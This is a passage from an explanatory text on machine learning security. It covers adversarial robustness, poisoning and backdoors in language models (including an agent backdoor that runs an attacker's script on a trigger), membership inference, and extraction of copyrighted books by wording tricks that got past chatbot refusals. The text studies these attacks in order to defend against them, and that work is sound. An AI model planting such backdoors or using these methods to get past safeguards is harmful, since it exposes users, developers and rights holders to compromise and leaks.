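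Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on adversarial examples made with the one-step attack. Its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although it still assigned high confidence to its remaining mistakes. Training on images with random noise of the same size hardly helped. Mądry and colleagues generated their training examples with projected gradient descent, and their networks reached an accuracy under attack of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10.

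If the inner maximum is close to zero for an image, no allowed change can fool the model on it. But developers never compute the true maximum, only the highest loss their attack finds, so a low value may mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be less robust than reported. They also describe a warning sign they call hardness inversion, in which a defence seems to do better against a stronger attacker. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can do anything that an attacker without them can, so if the better-informed attacker succeeds less often, the evaluation has missed some attacks that work.

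RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, reduces this problem by running the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, on every model. It mostly assesses robustness by attacks, not by proofs.

Adversarial training also requires a lot of computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts it at nine times the normal amount per training step when the inner attack takes ten steps. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and it can make it easier to work out which records are in the training data.

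### Certified predictions

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a given size can alter the model's answer. By 2019, exact proofs had not scaled beyond moderate-sized networks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter improved a method that works with a network of any size. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each copy and returns the most common label. The noise added to each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

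Suppose the model returns label A for a share p_A of all noisy copies, and no other label for more than p_B. The combined answer then stays A for any change δ with a length below

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Length here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, instead of the largest single change. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then R is about 0.64.

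The proof is easiest to follow with only two labels. Changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the defender needs to know how far A's share could fall. The worst possible model would have a flat border between A and B at right angles to the shift, so that the cloud moves straight across it. Even then, A's share would be

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − length of δ / σ)

which stays above one half as long as the length of δ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). Nothing in this argument depends on how the network works inside. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these shares alone.

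The defender can only estimate p_A by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability, not certainty. It also ensures only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. But the defender can use it without having the original image, because if an altered image's certified radius is larger than the attacker's change, the classifier must give the original the same label.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model labels correctly and can certify to the given distance.

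| Certified distance | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These distances are small. A change of length 1.0 can alter 1,000 pixels by 8/255. Attacks on ImageNet are usually limited to 4/255 per colour value, and changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by that much gives a length of about 6, twice the largest distance in the table.

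### Stickers on a stop sign

Changing pixels in a file is easier than changing what a camera sees, since distance, angle and light all vary. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) tested whether an attack could work despite this variation. The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a road-sign classifier give a particular wrong label. The attack succeeded in 100% of images taken in the laboratory and 84.8% of video frames recorded from a moving vehicle.

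That experiment attacked a research model that only had to name the sign. A car must first find the sign in a larger scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites a test by Lu and colleagues in which the same stickers did not fool the best object detectors of the time. But *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving.

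*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on a range of commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions, but overall success was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store the location of a sign once they detect it. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign from such a system may have to fool it in nearly every frame. If errors in different frames were independent, an attack that works on 84.8% of frames would succeed on ten frames in a row only 19% of the time.

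### Attackers who don't need small changes

Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The attacker could also cover the sign with a bag. A safe car must cope with missing signs anyway, because signs blow down in the wind.

The group looked for real systems whose attackers would have to keep their changes too small to notice, and sorted the cases they found by what the attacker is free to submit:

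| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody can notice | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that preserves its content | A pirated boxing broadcast, cropped or re-filmed from a screen |
| Anything that looks ordinary to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a certain content | A spam image, or malware that still works |
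| Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that recognises faces |

In most of these cases the attacker has no original image to stay close to. A spammer designs the advertisement from scratch, and people who watch a pirated match don't mind a strange border around the picture.

Robustness to small changes does not protect a model against these attackers. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, then the best defended model for that dataset, by changing only background pixels. The digits remained readable, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, and they typically needed six attempts to find a line that caused the image to be misclassified.

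Gilmer and colleagues' simplest example is the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training usually increases errors on unmodified images, so it can make this attack easier. They conclude that greater robustness to small changes has "no clear relationship to security" if defenders don't know what constraints their attackers face.

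Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this and explained why in a separate subsection. An attacker cares less about how many errors a model makes than about whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared by other models. The fast gradient sign method finds an error near most images in one step. On this view, a defender should weigh ordinary errors against errors under attack according to how often attackers are present. In one comparison, a particular robust model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

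Later work mostly supports the objection. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks and found that some would not have achieved a real attacker's goals, and others were academic demonstrations that nobody had an obvious reason to repeat. For network intrusion detectors, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever used gradients to evade detection. Real attackers normally can't see a detector's parameters, and simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical.

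### Progress on the small-change test

The usual reply is that the distance rule was only meant as a first test. Gilmer and colleagues themselves note that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended it as an easy-to-evaluate toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones. Rando and colleagues call passing this test necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A model that changes its answer when someone alters each pixel imperceptibly is unlikely to withstand an attacker with more freedom.

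Models still fail this test often. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported a robust accuracy of 74.97% on CIFAR-10, using a newer type of network and millions of synthetic training images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each dataset and the best accuracy of any ordinary model.

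| Dataset and limit | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

Part of the gap on unaltered images exists because the best ordinary models use better designs. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

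The most recent model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024, and newer work has often tried to reduce computation. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10 with a small network and a fast form of adversarial training, slightly above the best earlier fast method.

Even the 75% figure may be a little high. The top models in all three rows use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports that an attack designed to get around the method reduced a small test network's accuracy more than the standard attack did, although much of the improvement from MeanSparse remained.

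Larger models and more data are unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and fitted curves to the results, which predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues found that people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, and that about a tenth of the images no longer fitted their original labels. In one case, people no longer saw a horse in an altered picture of a horse, yet the rule still counted "horse" as the only correct answer. The distance rule is thus too strict for some images, as well as too lenient towards real attackers. A model could score 100% only by giving some answers that people would consider wrong, but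 the best models still fall some way short of even 90%.

### Why language models are harder to test

The distance rule works for images because a small change usually leaves the correct label intact. Rando and colleagues argue that nothing comparable exists for the safety of language models. Developers want a chatbot never to produce harmful text, whatever the user types, so there is no original input to measure a distance from. Attackers can use role-play, long conversations or strings of gibberish, and with some models they can also alter the parameters. It is also hard to decide what counts as an attack, because a model asked to repeat a harmful passage will output harmful text without revealing much of a weakness.

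The worst case is also harder to search for in language models. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but text consists of separate words or word fragments, and gradients are a poor guide to which one to substitute. Researchers often settle for a proxy, such as making the model begin its answer with "Sure, I can help you with that". People still find the strongest attacks on language models, whereas automated attacks found worse cases than people did for image classifiers, so a language model defence that withstands an automated search has passed a much weaker test.

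Certified defences need a precise limit on the attacker and an exact definition of failure, and researchers generally have neither for language models. Rando and colleagues see the same difficulty with prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

It is also hard to measure whether a defence works. Some automated judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence that uses a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers the judge misses. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, and no single accuracy figure shows how much less useful a defence makes a model. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so researchers may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

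## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers in language models

Poisoned training data can go months without causing harm, whereas an adversarial example causes harm as soon as the model answers. After an attacker plants the data, a developer trains and tests a model on it, and the harm begins only once people use the model. The attack violates the integrity of one company's dataset, but the victims may be customers of another company that built a product on the model.

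Language models are exposed to poisoning because most of their training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Permission to comment on a web page does not include authority over how a developer's model behaves.

### What each kind of poisoning requires

Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning by its effect. Indiscriminate poisoning, which they call availability poisoning, makes a model worse on all inputs. They class targeted poisoning and backdoors as integrity violations. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer to a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance, while a backdoor changes its answer to any input that contains the trigger.

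| Kind | What the attacker needs during training | What the attacker needs at deployment | Effect on ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | Usually a large share of the examples | Nothing | Accuracy falls |
| Targeted | A few examples built around a known input | Nothing | Almost none |
| Backdoor | Examples that link a trigger to a behaviour | An input that contains the trigger | Almost none |

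Developers can see indiscriminate poisoning in their usual measurements. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share p of a language model's training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative loss of quality was about C · pᵃ, where C and a depend on the model's size and on how long it has trained. If poison only shifted the parameters smoothly from their best values, a would be 2, and halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so this explanation must be incomplete.

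Targeted poisoning resembles the contractor's attack on one rival email. An attacker who also controls the labels can easily succeed by adding a few mislabeled copies of the target to the training data, so researchers mostly study attackers who can supply examples but not label them.

### The Kearns and Li bound

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li, models a learner that receives examples one at a time, where an adversary replaces each example with anything they like with probability η. The learner can keep its error below ε, whatever the data look like, only if η is below ε/(1 + ε), which is about 9.1% for an error of 10%. The spam-filter attacks succeeded with far less poison than this limit.

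*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short proof with only two possible inputs, u and v. Honest examples are u with probability 1 − ε and v with probability ε. Two candidate rules agree about u and disagree about v, so a learner who picks the wrong rule has an error of ε. The adversary controls a fraction η of the examples and always supplies v with the wrong label. The learner therefore sees v correctly labeled at a rate of (1 − η) · ε and wrongly labeled at a rate of η. These rates are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 10%, for example, one example in eleven is v with the correct label and one in eleven is v with the wrong label. The data then look the same whichever rule is true, so collecting more doesn't help.

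The limit depends on the errors being malicious, since learning remains possible when labels flip at random at any rate below one half. Diochnos distinguishes noise, where chance decides which examples the adversary may alter, from poisoning, where the attacker chooses them. A poisoner is at least as strong as the adversary in the proof, so the limit applies to poisoning too.

Kearns and Li also show that, for the finite families of rules they study, a learner that has enough data and nearly minimises its disagreements with the training examples will reach an error below ε if the corruption rate η is less than ε/4. For 10% error, that allows up to 2.5% corruption, far more than most attackers could manage on the web.

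Like the standard guarantee for clean data, this one concerns only average error, so it does not rule out a backdoor. If a trigger occurs in one ordinary input in a million, misbehaving every time it appears raises a model's error rate by only 0.0001 percentage points. The model can therefore meet the guarantee even though anyone who types the trigger can set off the backdoor.

### The 250-document study

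Researchers who studied poisoned language models also used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, typically 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that means 260 million poisoned tokens, so large models seemed fairly safe.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) challenged this assumption. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model's training data contained over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest's. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned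 documents at random through the training text. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each of the 24 resulting configurations three times, for 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model produced normal text until the trigger appeared and gibberish afterward.

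To measure this, the team gave each model 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and computed the perplexity of what it wrote next. A perplexity of 200 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if choosing among 200 equally likely ones. The text was noticeably worse once perplexity rose by 50.

With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. In Anthropic's account of the study, the final rise was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others. The attack failed at every size with 100 documents. In the largest model's training set, the 250 documents amounted to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the text. The Kearns and Li limit for 10% error is more than 50,000 times that share.

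It is not clear why dilution made so little difference. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text they train on. The training curves fit this explanation, since the two largest models began to respond after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents and the smallest after 150 to 250.

The team found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen rather than on their share of the data, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a chat model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

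There are reasons for caution about the figure of 250. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper, points out that producing gibberish is much simpler than secretly sending out data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading ones. Anthropic adds that the number of documents was never the attacker's main obstacle, because someone who could guarantee that one poisoned page gets into the training set could simply make that page longer.

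Which property this backdoor violates depends on the definition. Anthropic calls it a denial-of-service attack and imagines someone putting the trigger on certain websites so that models become unusable when they retrieve those pages. That fits Papernot and colleagues' definition of availability violations, which covers anything that keeps users from getting meaningful outputs. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term "availability poisoning" for attacks that damage the whole model. This model works normally without the trigger, so they would class the backdoor as an integrity violation. A backdoor that made the model reveal private data would violate confidentiality. All these backdoors begin with tampered training data, so a developer who prevents the tampering doesn't need to know what behaviour the attacker intended.

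### From planted comments to hijacked agents

Two studies from 2026 tested steps that the 250-document study had left out. The first step is getting the poison into a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted web comment would get that far. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in stored copies of pages and ran the pages through tools that developers use to prepare training text. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and filters for format, language and quality let through 5.5% of the remaining pages:

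0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

To get 250 poisoned documents into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250/0.0013). Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, though they assume the attacker can post on every page with comments. Advertisements failed because their content doesn't appear in the extracted text. Some developers have a language model rewrite their training text. This removed gibberish attacks like the one in the 250-document study, but about two thirds of planted claims survived.

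*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a harmful backdoor survives later training. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests on a computer's command line. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's web address. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time without touching the model again.

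One trigger was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on Anthropic's machines. In that case, the attacker needs no access at deployment. The table shows the share of test requests for which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

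| Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Ordinary tests did not detect the poisoning. After the first stage of training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On requests without a trigger, poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

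The most effective poison looked like everyday technical writing, such as a note about a software update, and stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command. Sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger were much less effective, reaching only 3.2% with the file path in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a habitual response but does not correct a false belief.

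These results required far more than 250 poisoned documents. At a rate of 0.1%, the training set contained about 500,000. If Graf and colleagues' estimate applied, an attacker would have to comment on about 385 million pages to place that many. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the largest agent issued the command for only 1.4% of requests, compared with 20% in a matching run at the full rate.

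The two studies also found opposite effects of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept the backdoor better. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another. After fine-tuning on clean data, their smallest model retained about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters retained under 15%. A fixed command tied to a trigger may last longer than a general preference. Neither group trained a model near the size of the leading ones.

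### Controls on data and checks on behaviour

If the violation is that outsiders can write to the training set, the most direct defence is to control who can do so. Other defences involve examining the documents' contents or the finished model's behaviour.

| Defence | What it can establish | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on who may add data | Only approved sources contribute | An approved source that carries outsiders' text |
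| Provenance records | Where each document came from | Poison from a source nobody suspects |
| Signed datasets and models | Nothing has changed since the signing | Poison that was there before the signing |
| Filtering | No document looks harmful | Poison that reads like ordinary text |
| Testing for triggers | The model behaves on the inputs tried | A trigger nobody tries |

Access limits, provenance records and signatures enforce the integrity of data or models. Filtering can only estimate from the content of the data whether they have been poisoned. Testing for triggers checks only the model's behaviour, so a model can pass even if its training data were poisoned.

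Cryptographic signatures work well against attacks that replace files in training data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack that could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large image dataset, for about $60. Some datasets list web addresses instead of storing the files, so an attacker can buy an abandoned address and put new content there. If the dataset's publisher also signed a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, developers would notice the swap. The signature would not help against a comment planted on the page before the publisher first copied it.

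Provenance records are most useful once someone finds poisoned data, because the developer can then look for other documents from the same source. Removing those documents from the dataset doesn't remove what the model learned from them, so the developer may have to retrain the model from the start.

If a small number of poisoned documents is enough for an attack, filters must catch nearly all of them. For example, if 10,000 poisoned documents reach a filter, it must stop more than 97.5% of them to let through fewer than 250, and more than 99% to let through fewer than 100. Vassilev and colleagues also mention differential privacy as a defence against targeted poisoning. It limits the influence of each record, so it protects less as the attacker adds records, and it may lower accuracy.

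Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. But inspecting a model is hard. One scanner, by Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), lets a suspect model generate text freely and searches that text for triggers the model memorised during training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to the trigger. Examining a model's internal activity can also fail. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an open model that switches from English to French when it reads a Latin phrase. Through most of the network, language probes still classified the triggered text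 as English.

Hu and colleagues recommend also checking an agent's commands before they run, because their backdoor must eventually issue a command, whatever its trigger looks like. These checks limit the harm but leave the corrupted model in place.

### Backdoors that tests cannot find

Some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it tell any applicant how to change the last few digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan.

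Let h be a model from honest training and h̃ one from the dishonest company. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test T that runs in a reasonable time,

|Pr(T accepts h) − Pr(T accepts h̃)|

is negligibly small. Like an attack, a test may be black-box, limited to queries, or white-box, with every parameter in view.

The black-box construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. The company adds a component that checks the input's small details for a valid signature and changes the answer if it finds one. Otherwise, the original model answers. Finding even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ would amount to forging a signature. These backdoors can also survive further training by the bank.

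In the white-box construction, the company uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Telling the resulting model from an honest one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof covers only certain simple networks. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), these have a single layer with weights drawn from a known random distribution, unlike the pre-trained models people use. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models, but relies on a form of program obfuscation that remains impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers a large class of deep networks. In its construction, backdoored and honest models follow nearly the same probability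 distribution, so even unlimited computing power would barely help a tester who has only the parameters.

All these proofs concern a dishonest trainer, who has much more control than someone who posts comments online. They don't show that the backdoors in the 250-document study are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because known statistical methods can detect traces of them.

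A customer can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Adding random noise to each input may destroy the hidden signal, but only if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. The customer can also demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training algorithm correctly. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, which the customer could supply. Producing it would take considerably more work than the training itself, and the customer must know which algorithm to ask for. It would not protect against poisoned documents, because running the algorithm correctly on a poisoned dataset would still produce a valid proof.

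## Taking training data and models out through queries

Some attackers learn from a model's answers to their queries, without changing the model as poisoning its training data would. They may want to recover the training data or copy the model itself. Both attacks violate confidentiality, but they break different people's policies.

Training data matter most to the people they describe or to those who own the rights to them, such as patients whose records trained a diagnostic model or a novelist whose book trained a chatbot. Many of these people have no contract with the attacker or the developer. The company that owns the model decides what to keep secret about it and on what terms to sell access. It may publish the model's parameters if it chooses, but it has no right to give up the secrecy of the patients' records.

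Ordinary access control decides who may open a file or send a query, and these attackers obey it. The patient records and the parameters can sit on a server that nobody has broken into while the model answers strangers' questions. Every answer depends on the parameters, which in turn depend on the training data, so every answer may reveal a little about both. A rule against such leaks must limit what someone can infer from answers they were allowed to receive. Like any ban on information flow, such a rule is beyond Schneider's monitor. (Attackers who steal a user's live data through an assistant work differently, by giving the assistant instructions.)

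### Membership inference as a statistical test

In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, and the attacker has a copy of his neighbour's medical record. If he can establish that the record was in the training set, he learns that his neighbour has the disease.

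The attack works because training lowers a model's loss on the examples it uses, usually by more than it lowers the loss on similar examples. A simple version has three steps:

1. Send the record to the model and note the probability it gives to the correct label.
2. Compute the loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability.
3. Guess "member" if the loss is below some threshold.

A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51. With a threshold of 0.1, the attacker would call the first record a member and the second a non-member.

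A fixed threshold makes many mistakes, because models also do well on typical records they have never seen. A better test compares how likely the observed loss is under each hypothesis:

Λ = Pr(this loss, if the record was in the data) / Pr(this loss, if it was not)

The attacker can estimate both probabilities by training their own models on similar data, some with the record and some without it. A low loss is weak evidence that an ordinary record was in the training data, since models trained without it would also do well on it, but it is much stronger evidence for a very unusual record.

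Average accuracy is a poor measure of the danger. An attack might recognise 1% of members with certainty and guess at random for everyone else. On an equal mix of members and non-members, it would be right 50.25% of the time, which looks harmless even though that 1% would have lost their privacy. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) argued that earlier research had underestimated the risk partly for this reason, and proposed a score that estimates how likely each record is to be a member. Existing defences also worked less well against its stronger attacks than their designers had reported.

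### From single passages to whole books

A language model can also reproduce its training text word for word, which gives the attacker the data and proves membership. Models memorise only part of their training data, and they memorise text more readily if it recurs there. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test for memorisation. Researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50, and count a success if it produces the next 50 exactly. The test works poorly on chatbots because their developers have trained them to hold conversations instead of continuing a given text.

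In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got around this by asking ChatGPT 3.5 to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. The model went on to produce passages of its training data. OpenAI had not disclosed that data, so the researchers compared the output with a large collection of text likely to overlap with it. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, which are extremely unlikely to occur by chance. The longest was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

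Ahmed and colleagues went after whole books. In August and September 2025, they tested four commercial models on 13 books, 11 of them under copyright in the United States:

1. They gave the model the start of a short passage from the beginning of the book, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word.
2. If the model refused, they sent the instruction again with random changes to its spelling, capitals and word order, up to 10,000 times.
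3. If the reply contained a long enough run of the true continuation, they kept asking for more until the model refused, announced the end of the book or used up the query budget.

They gave the model no text from the book beyond the opening words. To measure success, they looked for passages that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order, and discarded any shorter than 100 words. The share recovered is the number of matching words in the remaining passages divided by the length of the book. The table shows the best run for each model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

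| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

These figures do not rank the models by safety, because the team used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but a refusal doesn't prove that a model hasn't memorized the rest. The same model sometimes refused a request and later complied with an identical one. Even 4.0% of this book is about 3,200 words.

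Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of three more books, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. None of the four models got past the first step with *The Duchess War* or with a novel published in July 2025, after their training had ended. The team included the 2025 novel as a control, to check that the method doesn't give false positives on books a model has never seen.

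The providers had installed safeguards against this. Gemini's interface sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, until the team changed its settings and wording. Claude refused some requests when the limit on replies was 1,000 tokens, but none after the team cut it to 250. Checks on individual replies did not stop someone from collecting a book in several hundred pieces. The team told the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period.

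Anyone can buy these books, so their text is not secret. The rights holder's policy restricts copying, and courts disagree about whether a model breaks it. Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling, under appeal, that both the reproduced text and the memorised copy inside the model can infringe copyright. In two American cases, judges found that training can be fair use, within limits, and noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their works. Extracting a private letter that a web crawler had picked up would be a clearer loss of confidentiality, though a letter that appears once is harder to extract than a famous novel with many copies online.

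### Differential privacy

Any useful medical model reveals something about the people in its training data. A model that has learned from patient records that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, reveals something about every smoker, including those whose records the hospital never had. Differential privacy allows this and requires only that adding or removing any one record make little difference to the model that training produces.

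Let M be a training procedure, which makes some random choices, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The privacy parameter ε limits how much the presence of one record can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The other parameter, δ, allows a small exception to this limit and is normally tiny.

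If δ is 0, the definition puts a ceiling on what membership inference can achieve. By Bayes' rule, an attacker who sees the model should multiply their prior odds of membership by the ratio of the two probabilities, which cannot exceed e^ε. Suppose ε = 1 and the attacker starts out thinking membership as likely as not. Their odds can rise from 1:1 to at most 2.718:1, so their belief can reach at most

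e / (1 + e) ≈ 73%

The ceiling rises quickly with ε:

| ε | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 16.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

The same inequality limits the statistical test. With ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most 2.7% of members. These limits hold for any attack method and any number of queries, even if the attacker has the model's parameters, because anything the attacker computes from the model depends on the training data only through the model.

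The developer enforces this limit by changing the training method. At each step, the usual method works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient separately for each example.
2. Shrink any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit.
3. Add up the gradients, add random noise in proportion to that limit, and adjust the parameters.

The limit reduces how much any one example can influence the model, and the noise hides the influence that remains. The developer adds up the privacy loss over all the steps to get a total ε and δ.

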